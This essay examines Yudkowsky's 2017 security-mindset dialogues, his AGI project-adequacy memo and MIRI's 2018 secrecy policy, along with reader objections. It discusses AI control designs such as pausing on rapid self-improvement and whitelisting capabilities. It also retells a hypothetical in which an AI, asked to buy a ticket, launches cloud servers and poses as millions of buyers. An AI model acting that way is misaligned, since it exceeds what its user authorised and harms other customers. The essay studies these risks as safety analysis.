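# Security mindset and secrecy in a safety-focused AGI project

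## The essays, the policy and the questions they raise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from advanced AI. In November 2017 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anyone who wants to build such AI safely has to work the way the best computer-security engineers do and keep the research private. A year later MIRI decided to keep most of its own results private. Neither practice was normal in AI, where engineers mostly built a system, watched how it broke and repaired it, and researchers mostly published what they found.

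Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, traces the ambition to build AGI from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, to the mission statement of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. An idea from alignment work may also help capabilities, and it is hard to tell beforehand which ideas will.

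Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their aim was to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Within about three years he had concluded that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. According to MIRI's own history, the staff worked mainly on mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018. In 2017 the leadership, watching the money and the progress in AI, began to think that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon, and added a set of engineering-heavy research directions. (They lost confidence in the institute's research directions in 2020, and MIRI now argues for stopping AI development altogether.)

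Nate Soares, whose name is on the 2018 announcement, was then MIRI's executive director and is now its president. His MIRI biography, *Nate Soares*, lists earlier engineering jobs at Google and Microsoft. He and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

### Where the security mindset comes from

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "security mindset" from Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security. He drew on *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (Schneier, 2008), which ran in *Wired* on 20 March 2008. Schneier reposted it on his own site five days later as *The Security Mindset*.

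Schneier's essay opens with a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

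Schneier writes that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how someone could make them fail. He suspected that this mindset is far harder to teach than any technical specialty, including cryptography.

Some of his readers objected at once. One, signing as Fred P, replied that good engineers also think about failure, intentional or not. Another, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as too much sideways force on a building, a flood under the foundations or lightning on a power line, while security people study failures that somebody has arranged. But he conceded that accidents are often orders of magnitude more common than malice, so in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to. Much of the later quarrel about AGI repeats this exchange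 with higher stakes.

*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains why anyone should mind a tube of ants. According to the post, security people dislike even harmless failures because a clever adversary can sometimes combine several of them into a dangerous one.

### The four documents

Yudkowsky published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the first of his two dialogues, through MIRI on 25 November 2017. It is a fictional conversation in a conference hotel between Amber, a philanthropist who would like a more reliable internet, and Coral, a security professional who does most of the explaining. Coral splits Schneier's idea into ordinary paranoia and the full security mindset. Ordinary paranoia, which plenty of programmers can manage, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one.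 The full security mindset adds the habit of removing the assumptions on which a system's safety rests, so that the designer no longer has to out-think every attacker. Coral uses the term "safety-story" for the chain of factual claims from which it would follow that a system is safe, and wants that story to rest on as few claims as possible.

Schneier had not drawn this distinction, and Yudkowsky knew it. In his dialogue, Amber suggests that Coral has stolen the term for a new idea. Coral replies that professionals already use it to mean the deeper skill, and that only the intermediate level is new. *Security Mindset*, a reference page on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings, describes the change as a move from spotting and patching flaws, which could go on forever, to producing the strong positive argument for security that a secure system needs.

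The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, followed on 26 November. Amber has put money into a company that has raised a hundred million dollars to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to start thinking about security once there is a prototype and a small pilot market. Coral thinks the project is beyond help, because nobody can bolt robustness on afterwards and because building it in takes longer. Mr Topaz, who worries a great deal about competitors and very little about his own drones, reads as a portrait of an AGI developer in a hurry. (In the earlier dialogue Yudkowsky steps out of character to say that he has AGI in mind.)

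Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) in the same month as the dialogues, but MIRI did not publish it until 30 May 2022. It began as an informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never produced a revision they were happy with. They eventually released the old draft, lightly edited, with reminders of its date throughout. The bare criteria had been public since a 2017 strategy post, and MIRI repeated them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The 2022 release first made public how Yudkowsky graded projects on each criterion and what he thought of DeepMind and OpenAI.

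MIRI's update of 22 November 2018 is the only one of the four that announces a policy. In it, Soares (2018) called MIRI's research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. Several staff members wrote parts of the text, and Soares endorsed the whole.

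None of these documents reports a test of its advice. Two are fiction, one is a memo of opinion that includes some admitted guesswork, and Soares wrote that he was conveying what he believed about secrecy without trying to persuade every rational reader. The documents are good sources for what Yudkowsky and Soares thought, but other evidence is needed to judge whether they were right.

### The six dimensions

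Yudkowsky began the 2017 memo from a complaint, that a researcher who wanted to work on AGI for the common good had literally no project to join. A good project, he wrote, would need all of the following:

- Trustworthy command. The people with legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, including any running AGI, have to be trustworthy.
- Research closure. The organisation has to be able to keep its code and ideas within a trustworthy group, where the default elsewhere is to release them.
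- Strong operational security. Outsiders such as foreign intelligence agencies must not be able to get the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- Common good commitment. Leaders and staff have to be credibly committed to the welfare of people now and to a good long-run future.
- Alignment mindset. Somebody with real technical authority needs a deep security mindset together with an understanding of how AI systems think, and everybody on the project has to expect alignment to be very hard and very dangerous.
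- Requisite resources. The project needs enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious competitors.

Yudkowsky graded each dimension from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and added "excellent" for command, operational security and resources, though he said he tended to see only adequate and inadequate. The grades don't average out when projects merge. If a project with adequate closure joins one with improving closure, he reasoned, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, which he counted as inadequate.

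### Building, publishing and theft

People discussing these documents can easily confuse three things that Yudkowsky graded separately. Security mindset is about how a project builds its system. Closure is about what the project chooses not to publish. Operational security (opsec) is about what other people can take, whether they break in from outside or already work there.

His grades for opsec are the most concrete. At "token", random people cannot wander through the building. At "improving", the project encrypts its files and staff in its closed group sign non-disclosure agreements, which is enough to stop an amateur. At "adequate", the AGI runs on machines with no outside connection, in a room with security-cleared guards, and a major government could not quietly take the code without an unusual effort.

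A laboratory that publishes everything it learns could have all of that in place. Closure consists of attitudes and habits. Under token closure, a researcher is allowed to hold back a discovery but meets social disapproval, because a colleague will say that somebody else will publish something similar in six months anyway. Under adequate closure, everyone agrees with the secrecy, and the project gives each member only the information their task needs, a practice called compartmentalization.

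A project can be strong on one of the three and very weak on the others. The clearest real example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, as Coral points out in MIRI's first dialogue. They also publish their source code, so the project has security mindset but no closure. Mr Topaz could keep the drone software secret and hire guards for the servers, but his drones would still give money to the first person who worked out how to fool them. A laboratory that never publishes its methods may still lose them to a spy.

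Yudkowsky treated the three separately when he judged real companies. He wrote in 2017 that to have a chance of success, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would have to close its research off within an inner group, add adequate opsec, "somehow" acquire alignment mindset inside that group, and let trustworthy people command it. He thought alignment mindset was by far the hardest of these to get.

He nonetheless wanted all three, and time links them. Careful building takes longer, so a careful project needs lead time, meaning the period for which it could pause or slow down before a rival reached the same capability. The project would lose most of the benefit of that lead if the rival got its code.

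### Where the views part

People can accept every definition above and still reject the advice. Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

One question is whether AI systems put pressure on their safeguards as an attacker would. Coral claims that this can happen without a hostile mind, as long as some process searches for and favours the rare states in which a system misbehaves. Yudkowsky calls this adverse optimization pressure. A training procedure might create it, or a capable system looking for ways to reach a goal. If either does, a safeguard that survives years of ordinary accidents may still fail quickly. If AI systems mostly fail the way bridges do, Cahalan's concession applies and the engineer is the one to listen to.

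The colleague who says that somebody else will publish the idea in six months might be correct. Whether withholding research preserves a lead depends largely on how fast other groups rediscover ideas and whether a lack of ideas is what limits them. Hiding ideas helps less if those groups mainly lack computing power.

In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral tells Amber to expect a secure version of a novel project to take at least 50% longer or two extra years, whichever is less, and calls that a very optimistic lower bound. Soares expected secrecy to have the opposite effect. He thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research on balance, since researchers could think more freely when they didn't have to worry about where an idea might lead. Both could be right, because Coral is talking about building and Soares about publishing. But a project that follows all of the advice is subject to both effects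 combined, while its rivals continue at their own pace.

Secrecy conflicts with security mindset because it limits outside scrutiny, the examination of a project's work by people it does not employ or direct. Coral says that when somebody in computer security proposes a new way to secure a system, everyone traditionally gathers around to look for reasons it might fail. A closed project does without most of those people. Soares expected MIRI's policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback from researchers elsewhere and more difficulty for prospective donors in judging whether the work deserved support. Donors can decline to give, but everyone else has to live with whatever a closed AGI project builds, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a careful project from a careless one.

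## The case for building AGI with a security mindset

Yudkowsky argues almost entirely from computer security, a field whose engineers already expect clever people to attack what they build. The first dialogue is about how these engineers think. The sequel is about why most organisations can't adopt that way of thinking by hiring an adviser or adding it late, and about the time it takes.

### What random testing misses

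In MIRI's first dialogue, Amber doesn't see why security should be a separate subject, since programmers already have to stop their programs from crashing, and a crash is also something they did not expect. Coral answers with a calculation. Suppose a system takes in one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system do something its designer never intended, a random input has a probability of only about 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of being one of them. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a hundred billion years would get through fewer than 10²⁸ and would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

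An attacker who understands the system reads the code, finds a step that relies on a false assumption, and works backwards to an input that exploits it, rather than trying inputs at random. Even an attacker with partial hints, who learned after each try whether one more bit was right, would need only about 8,000 tries.

Amber concludes that programmers are up against an enemy who may be smarter than they are. Coral calls this almost right, but to her the optimization pressure is what matters, whether or not an enemy is behind it. If a system has no misbehaving states, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.

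*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI system to buy a ticket, and the system starts up cloud servers and poses as millions of buyers at different addresses. The user's odds improve and other customers lose out, even though the user wants to work with the AI and the AI is trying to comply. The ticket seller had presumably assumed that one address meant roughly one buyer, and the AI got around that assumption while looking for better odds.

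Coral's arithmetic shows that random tests cannot rule such gaps out. Whether real AI systems go looking for them is an empirical matter that no sum about kilobytes will settle. (Amber expects Mr Topaz to say that drones are a different problem from operating systems, and critics make the same reply about training AI.)

### The password file

A computer that lets people log in has to recognise their passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the password file, and puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Coral objects that the system is now safe only if nobody can read that part of the disk, and that the special code guarding it may well have more bugs than the rest of the code because it runs less often.

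Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker who can steal the file may be able to steal the key. Amber points out that the attacker now has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks why, by that logic, Amber doesn't hide seven keys in seven places.

Hiding seven keys instead of one adds little security because the thefts are far from independent. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting into each hiding place, and the thefts were independent, the chance of collecting all seven keys would be one in ten million. But an attacker who has read the encrypted file and the first two keys has probably found a way to bypass the file system and read the disk directly, which also exposes the other five. The chance of losing everything is then close to one in ten, about the same as with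 a single key. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

Coral's solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer instead keeps a one-way hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still doesn't have a password to log in with. The designer also adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that the thief has to attack every account separately. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash function turns out to be broken. But she no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, an assumption that all of Amber's extra keys relied on.

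Hiding a secret in several places can still be sound. niconiconi, a commenter under MIRI's first dialogue, gave the example of Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key among several trustees so that a thief has to corrupt most or all of them. Those thefts are close to independent. The Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network, encourages volunteers to use different operating systems so that one flaw doesn't expose everybody. niconiconi admitted that this helps only a little, because they all run the same Tor program. Coral can accept these examples because her complaint was about seven keys on one disk, but she does want a main line of defence that works by itself. She says that if somebody applies twenty amateur codes in sequence and hopes that one will hold, an NSA intern will break them all in an afternoon.

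Another commenter there, a former security consultant called daozaich, thought that even the hashed password was a poor defence. The user still sends the password to the server at every login, so a bug that leaks the server's memory can leak the password too, and a fake website can ask for it. daozaich sketched a login in which the user's browser proves that it has the password without sending it, and complained that nobody was using a proper solution. The criticism rather supports Coral's method, because she had mentioned in passing that something might read the password out of memory, and daozaich's login doesn't rely on the assumption that nothing will.

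### Writing down the safety-story

Coral suggests an exercise for learning to think this way, though she calls it screwy and doubts that it will work. You write down the story your belief in the system's security rests on, check that it includes every factual assumption, and ask whether you believe those assumptions.

The wording turns out to be the hard part. Amber offers "the login system works to keep out attackers", and Coral rejects it because it only expresses what the designer wants. "Nobody can guess the password" has the same fault, and so does "the password has high-enough entropy". (Entropy here counts possibilities. An attacker facing n bits of entropy has about 2ⁿ equally likely passwords to try.) Coral is after claims that contain no hopes:

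- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion tries in total.

Fifty bits is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a trillion tries would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. Coral then bases the trillion limit on three smaller claims: the system rejects tries less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, which allows roughly 780 billion tries, so the attacker makes fewer than a trillion if all three claims are true.

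All of those limits concern an attacker who guesses through the login page. Coral doesn't mention that somebody who has stolen the file of hashes can guess on their own machines, as fast as those machines allow. By daozaich's rule of thumb, a password under 45 bits is then lost, and anyone with one under 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. So Coral's 50-bit passwords are in doubt if the file is stolen, which is the very situation designers use hashes for. The claim "nobody can guess the password" already had this problem, but it is much easier to see once the claims are about seconds and connections.

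Yudkowsky wrote that he was attempting something similar for AGI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a factual claim about training. Neural networks learn mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce a measured error. In his draft, he conceded that some settings of those numbers would produce a system that could work out how to kill its programmers. He then claimed that gradient descent on a certain error measure reaches only settings with certain properties, and that no setting with those properties produces such a system. He admitted that this was still too goal-laden. The draft also leaves most of its terms unspecified, and nobody can check it until somebody names the properties.

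### Stray email and crashes

Some companies sent automatic email with donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, in the sender's address because they didn't want replies. When somebody registered the domain, he began to receive bounced messages, some with the original text attached, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Yudkowsky took the case from the Princeton blog post on harmless failures, which describes two ways the companies could have avoided the trouble. They could have thought hard about what mail might go to that address, or they could have noticed the failure and fixed it even though it looked harmless. According to the post, the second approach always protects you, even if you aren't clever enough to foresee the problem.

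Coral has no idea what happens to a bounced email and doesn't want to have to study it. She would rather stop bounces from triggering replies, strip the original text out of them, control the reply address herself, or not send bank statements in plain text at all. Her case doesn't depend on how likely somebody was to register the domain.

Some readers thought this was a poor example of a deep skill. AlexMennen found the attack straightforward and saw missing it as a failure of ordinary paranoia. Stuart_Armstrong replied that most things are obvious in retrospect. ChristianKl added that even if only one in 10,000 people who could make the mistake did so, plenty of mail would still end up at the domain.

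OpenBSD is reputed to treat every crash as a critical security hole, which follows from the same reasoning. A programmer with ordinary paranoia asks whether a thief could use the crash to steal data, and lowers the bug's priority if nobody can show how. Coral takes the crash as proof that her beliefs about that code are false. If the code has already done one thing she thought impossible, she can't be sure what else it will do.

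An OpenBSD user, whose comments a reader named Vadim Fomin passed on, said the system did not work this way. OpenBSD often crashes programs on purpose. For example, programs can misuse one formatting instruction to write into memory. Linux and macOS document the danger but let such programs run, whereas OpenBSD kills them. A program can also declare in advance which system functions it needs, and OpenBSD stops it if it tries to use any other. Coral was therefore at least partly wrong about the practice, but these examples largely support her principle, because if unexpected behaviour means that the designer no longer understands the code, stopping is safer than carrying on.

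Such strictness has drawbacks. In LWN's *Security bugs* (2007), a discussion among readers of a Linux news site, one programmer objected that the vast majority of bugs cause only minor failures, and that giving them all top priority had led OpenBSD into "version paralysis" while the rest of the world moved along. Another comment in the thread defended the usual practice of ranking bugs by severity and accepting that some holes stay open, as some will in OpenBSD too.

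### Pauses and permissions for an AGI

Yudkowsky applies the idea to AGI in the same dialogue. He had once talked about measuring how fast a growing AI system was improving, so that it would not do too much unsupervised thinking if it made a breakthrough overnight. The person he was talking to thought an AGI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that the builders shouldn't have to guess how fast it would improve. They should make the system suspend itself whenever it has improved by more than a set amount, and let it continue only after a programmer has checked its progress. The pause would then come at the same point whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond.

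Yudkowsky reasons the same way about what the system may do. He prefers a whitelist, which lets the system use only methods that an operator has approved. When the system discovers a new capability, it waits for approval before using it, so it does nothing new while the operator is asleep. A blacklist of forbidden methods, backed by a suspend button, works only if the operator is present, attentive and quick enough to prevent a disaster.

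He also has a general reason for this design approach. In his view, an AGI that would hurt its builders if it gained vast powers in a millisecond is already in some sense trying to hurt them, and only its weakness is stopping it. He argues that builders should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something and rely on their defences to ensure that it finds nothing. He calls such a search a silly use of computing power.

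Both designs bring in new assumptions. To pause at the right point, the builders need a measure that rises whenever the system becomes more dangerous, and a suspension that the system cannot get around. To approve methods one by one, the operator has to understand what each method does. Yudkowsky concedes some of this when he writes that the pause protects people so long as the system works as intended. He would still rather worry about a system that hurts people because of some other mistake than about one that hurts them while working exactly as designed. Coral's standard, that two true assumptions are better than one false one, seems right here. By that standard, it is better to accept the new assumptions if builders can trust their measure of improvement more than their guess about how fast the system will improve. Yudkowsky does not describe such a measure in the dialogue, or explain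 how to draw up a whitelist.

### Why an adviser is not enough

In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral tells Amber that building a new secure operating system takes three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, and that one of them has to be a cofounder. Amber had assumed that a company building something new could bring in an adviser with security mindset. Coral replies that an adviser has limited political capital and has to win an argument every time she wants something inconvenient, such as leaving network services off by default. Sooner or later, Coral says, the person in charge starts negotiating with the adviser as if the requirements were her personal preferences.

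So the founder needs the skill, or at least a trusted cofounder who has it. Coral doubts that a founder without it could pick that cofounder, and cites what she calls the design paradox of Paul Graham, a programmer, essayist and startup investor. People with good taste in user interfaces recognise it in others, but most heads of big companies lack it and can't tell who has it. She says Samsung couldn't hire a second Steve Jobs, because its executives couldn't tell him from somebody who was good at pretending to be him. A commenter thought the idea came from an essay in which Graham describes business people trying to hire good programmers, with equally bad results.

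Coral cites login pages as evidence. Many successful websites require capitals, lowercase letters and numbers, which encourages "Password1!" and rules out "correct horse battery staple", a much harder phrase to guess. She infers that nobody in those companies had both the knowledge and the standing to object. One reader answered that checking for a digit is easy while measuring entropy is hard, since a server can't determine how a user came up with a password like "aaaaaaaaaa". The same reader argued that most companies have little to lose from a bad login page. Their carelessness therefore doesn't show how a company would behave if its drones were carrying cash.

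Another commenter had watched a large medical-equipment company learn to recognise the skill. It made an in-house developer its head of security, paid for consultants and training, and sent him to hacker conferences. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire real professionals. A different company tried the same thing, but its security people eventually quit because they had too little influence within the company. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that Coral is too pessimistic about hiring but right about the need for authority.

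PayPal is a more awkward example for Coral. She had called a project as hard as a secure operating system "totally, irretrievably doomed" if it started without somebody with the full security mindset at its head. Yet as a critic pointed out, PayPal owed much of its success to fighting fraud, although nobody there initially expected fraud to be a problem. Coral could say that PayPal's Max Levchin had the talent all along. If so, a founder's early plans are a poor guide to whether the talent is there, and she condemned Mr Topaz on little more than his early plans.

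### Building it in from the start

Amber still thinks security can wait, because if somebody foolishly builds an operating system that gives access to anyone, a programmer could add a password prompt to every internet-facing service in a couple of days. Coral replies that everything behind the prompt would be as fragile as before. Each part an attacker can reach is a liability, and so is each part that those parts interact with, and so on inwards. The builders have to make all of it robust, so they have to leave a lot out. OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code with the same care.

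Readers found a good counterexample to Coral's claim that everything has to be robust. Qubes is an operating system that keeps programs apart in separate virtual machines. If the isolation holds, a flaw in the web browser doesn't expose programs in the other machines. To a first approximation, only the hypervisor, the software that maintains the isolation, has to be right. Qubes gives much less support to Amber's plan, because its designers made isolation their top priority before they wrote any code, accepted a restricted interface and slower graphics, and had security experts in charge. Information can also leak between the virtual machines, and isolation doesn't help if the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. The two people arguing about Qubes eventually agreed that really secure software needs security as a goal from the beginning, although one of them offered Apple's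 iOS as an exception.

Mr Topaz has a better reason for waiting than Amber does. He argues that until there is a prototype, nobody knows how customers will use the drones, so any security plan would be speculation. Coral answers that all startups' business plans turn out to be wrong too. Founders write them anyway, because a plan helps them see which beliefs to test first and when one of them has failed. Graham seems closer to Topaz on this. A reader of MIRI's second dialogue quoted his advice that startups should ignore "heavy-duty security at first", because a first version that is too big and rigid won't evolve into something users want. Graham is also the only investor Coral names as perhaps able to identify executives who can do security well.

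### The odds

Amber asks Coral to help the drone company anyway, since raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral answers that such help multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts Mr Topaz's odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against. Some very tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which raises his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The advice would have to improve the odds more than 100,000-fold to reach Amber's 10%, which is 9 to 1 against.

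A project with better foundations gains far more from the same advice. If it starts with a 15% chance of success, its odds are 15 to 85. Improving those odds fivefold makes them 75 to 85, which is a chance of about 47%. The gain is 32 percentage points, about 80,000 times Mr Topaz's gain. Plotting probability against the logarithm of the odds gives the logistic curve of the dialogue's title, an S-shaped line that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral wants people to work on projects in the steep part and give up on those at the bottom.

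But the one-in-a-million figure is Coral's guess about a man she has never met. The critic who brought up PayPal asked whether she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. If she allowed a 1% chance that she had misjudged Mr Topaz, and his project had a 15% chance of success in that case, his overall chance would be about 0.15%. The fivefold improvement would bring it to about 0.47%. That is still a bad bet, but the gain is roughly 800 times larger than the one she calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. Coral tells everybody else to look for the assumptions they rely on, but her own estimate assumes that she can recognise a hopeless project from a friend's description.

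### What the dialogue claims about time

Amber could instead ask her friends to fund a competitor that beats Mr Topaz to market with secure drones. Coral finds this nightmarish, because security takes time. She says a careful novel project takes at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same tools, insights, people and resources.

If the careless version would take three years, the careful version needs at least 50% longer, or four and a half years. If the careless version would take six years, half of that is three years, so the two-year figure applies and the careful version needs at least eight. The two limits are equal at four years. The formula adds a smaller percentage to long projects, 33% for the six-year one, but Coral's figure is only a minimum, and she is not predicting that long projects will take so little extra time. She gives no data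 for it, and only measurements from real projects could show whether it is about right.

Amber wonders whether good practice might make everything so much cleaner that the careful team finishes first. Coral thinks this is impossible if everyone has the same tools and insights, because a team could then turn any unusually fast way of working carefully into an even faster way of working carelessly.

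The argument holds up, with some limits. A careless team can always copy the careful team's method, so with equal knowledge its fastest route can't be slower. To be strictly faster, it has to find steps it can drop without losing the time later. Some careful steps save more time than they take, as when a programming language catches mistakes early and saves weeks of debugging, so a competent careless team keeps them. It fixes the bugs that turn up in ordinary testing, using methods that are adequate for ordinary bugs, and then ships. It drops the steps that guard only against the rare inputs in Coral's first calculation, and ordinary testing will never expose the omission.

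So between two otherwise equal projects, the careless one is never slower and is usually somewhat faster, but nothing in the argument supports a figure of 50% or two years. The argument also holds only if the careless product is worth finishing. A payments company gains nothing by launching an insecure product first if fraud losses then put it out of business.

A commenter concluded that the first AGI will probably come from people who worried little about the dangers if several groups are competing, they differ in how much they worry, and some believe the first to succeed will gain unassailable dominance. Adding a safer competitor could even make things worse, because Coral expects Mr Topaz's chance of building a secure system to fall by a factor of ten if he feels a competitor close behind him and rushes. But her estimate assumes equal resources. A careful project can still come first if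 it has far more resources than its rivals or, in her words, "some other kind of very major advantage".

### One skill or two

John_Maxwell had recently taken a computer security course when he read the first dialogue, and he doubted that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia were separate skills. In a comment under MIRI's post, he said he thought they lay on a continuum, partly because the exam scores in his class had a single peak. He would have expected two peaks if people either had the talent or lacked it. This is weak evidence, because a talent as rare as the one Coral describes would hardly produce a second peak in one classroom.

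His experience at work matters more. Attackers compromised one company's website because an engineer had used the standard print function on a page where the rules required a special safe version. Anyone could have caught the mistake by searching the code for the standard function, but nobody did. He concluded that most software is insecure because most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia. Breaches are rare, and employees don't get promoted for silently preventing them.

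Amber makes much the same objection in the dialogue, and Coral answers that real categories are often fuzzy. She still thinks that the person who first demanded a number in every password was reasoning differently from the person who thought of measuring entropy. Yudkowsky's side conceded more on whether people can learn the skill. A commenter who had discussed the second dialogue with him before it came out agreed, under MIRI's post, that he hadn't given much evidence that security mindset is often untrainable. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had wanted to draw attention to the hypothesis rather than defend it in detail. The answer affects whether an AGI project can train the people it already has, as John_Maxwell's view implies, or mostly has to find people who already have the skill, starting with a founder, as Coral's view implies.

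### Paying people to break it

Several readers asked why Coral didn't propose a bounty. The company could release a trial version in a sealed-off environment and pay anyone who broke it. One reader suggested $10 million for each hole. This would be better than more testing, because people would really be trying to break the system. Others replied that companies already run bounties and then refuse to pay for flaws that the person in charge considers minor. Mr Topaz would probably do the same. He already thinks it silly to worry about buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has room for and the excess overwrites other memory.

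Even an honest bounty measures only how expensive a system seems to be to break, which is narrower than safety. Ozment (2004) proposed rating software by its "cost to break" and noted that several security firms already offered prizes for breaking their own products. If a $10 million prize goes unclaimed, probably nobody who wanted the money could find a hole for less than that. But someone who could steal $50 million through the drones has reason to look for longer. The builders also still have no safety-story to explain why the system holds. The reader who proposed the sealed-off version had excluded AGI from the suggestion from the start.

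### Living with some insecurity

A reader who had worked at a fraud-prevention consultancy questioned whether lax security is a mistake. The reader thought that some identity thief probably already has your credit-card details, and nothing terrible has happened. Companies would like to lose less money to fraud each year, but it is a tiny fraction of their costs. A hundredfold rise would put them out of business, but they think that unlikely, so they don't buy the elaborate protection that security experts recommend. Another reader replied that someone who notices many small security holes should be unsure whether one of them will suddenly grow.

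LessWrong, where this exchange took place, has made the same choice. Its staff write in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* that they have no immediate plans to change anything, and that they would consider a dedicated audit of their code only if it became cheaper.

Coral accepts more of this than her critics allow. She says that fixing bugs as they show up is a sensible use of limited resources for software that isn't connected to the internet, handles no money or valuable data, and can't injure anyone. To see whether the drones might qualify on other grounds, she asks whether they carry only a small part of the company's cash on any day, whether the company could reimburse every customer if it lost everything in transit, and whether somebody checks paper receipts daily, so that a problem would be noticed in time. Amber says no. A bank can tolerate fraud because it notices the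 losses, can cover them, and can spend more on protection when they rise. An AGI project could take the same attitude if its system's failures were also small, visible and recoverable. Yudkowsky thinks the failure that matters would be none of these. If he is wrong, it is hard to see why a project should accept Coral's delay.

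## The case for keeping AGI research closed

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy mainly to protect the lead that a careful project needs. When MIRI closed its own research a year later, it was not racing anybody to a finished AGI, and Soares argued mostly that his researchers would think faster in private. You can accept either argument without the other, and what happened at MIRI is evidence mainly about Soares's argument.

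### How closed is closed enough

In the 2017 memo, Yudkowsky graded the two practices like this:

| Grade | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Researchers can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A group within the project keeps code, designs and lessons learned to itself, with the leaders' approval | Encrypted files; members of the closed group sign non-disclosure agreements |
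| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and members get only the information they need | Everyone passes government-style screening; guards watch an offline server room; a major government cannot steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
| Excellent | No such grade | Military-grade security |

A project at the "improving" grade of closure can look quite closed. Some members understand why the work has to stay private, and their colleagues don't assume that a cautious researcher is boasting or avoiding writing papers. The project falls short because the rest of the organisation doesn't share those members' reasons for privacy.

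Closure also depends on who is in charge. By Yudkowsky's standard, a trustworthy board would not object to the engineers keeping a way to erase the disks in case that board suddenly decided to open-source the AI. He had in mind Elon Musk, who was on OpenAI's board when Yudkowsky wrote the memo and had apparently wanted in December 2015 to open-source superhuman AI.

He was wary of military-grade security, although it would presumably stop more thieves. Only organizations such as governments can provide it, and he could not see how a project could accept their protection and remain under leadership he trusted.

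### The argument from lead time

Yudkowsky explained near the end of the memo why "adequate" has to be so strict. His argument has five steps:

1. The builders of the first AGI will spend at least a year unable to use it safely for the job he cares about most, which is to make sure that nobody else destroys the world soon afterwards.
2. During that year, the same system can already destroy the world. Somebody who has the code only needs to take out the safeguards, give up some transparency in exchange for power, and run it at full strength.
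3. If the code reaches the public, somebody will do this. If it reaches only several governments or groups of commercial spies, at least one of them will probably misjudge the danger, and each will fear the others.
4. Leaked ideas are nearly as bad. With the key ideas and the lessons about design, a careless group could build an unaligned AGI with 10% as much labour and in less time.
5. The project therefore has to keep its code and ideas inside, and it has to be far enough ahead that nobody else gets there unaided before it has finished.

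The first four steps are assumptions, for which he gave no data, and only the last is an inference. He described the year of danger as part of the scenario he considered most likely, and said he would expect the 10%.

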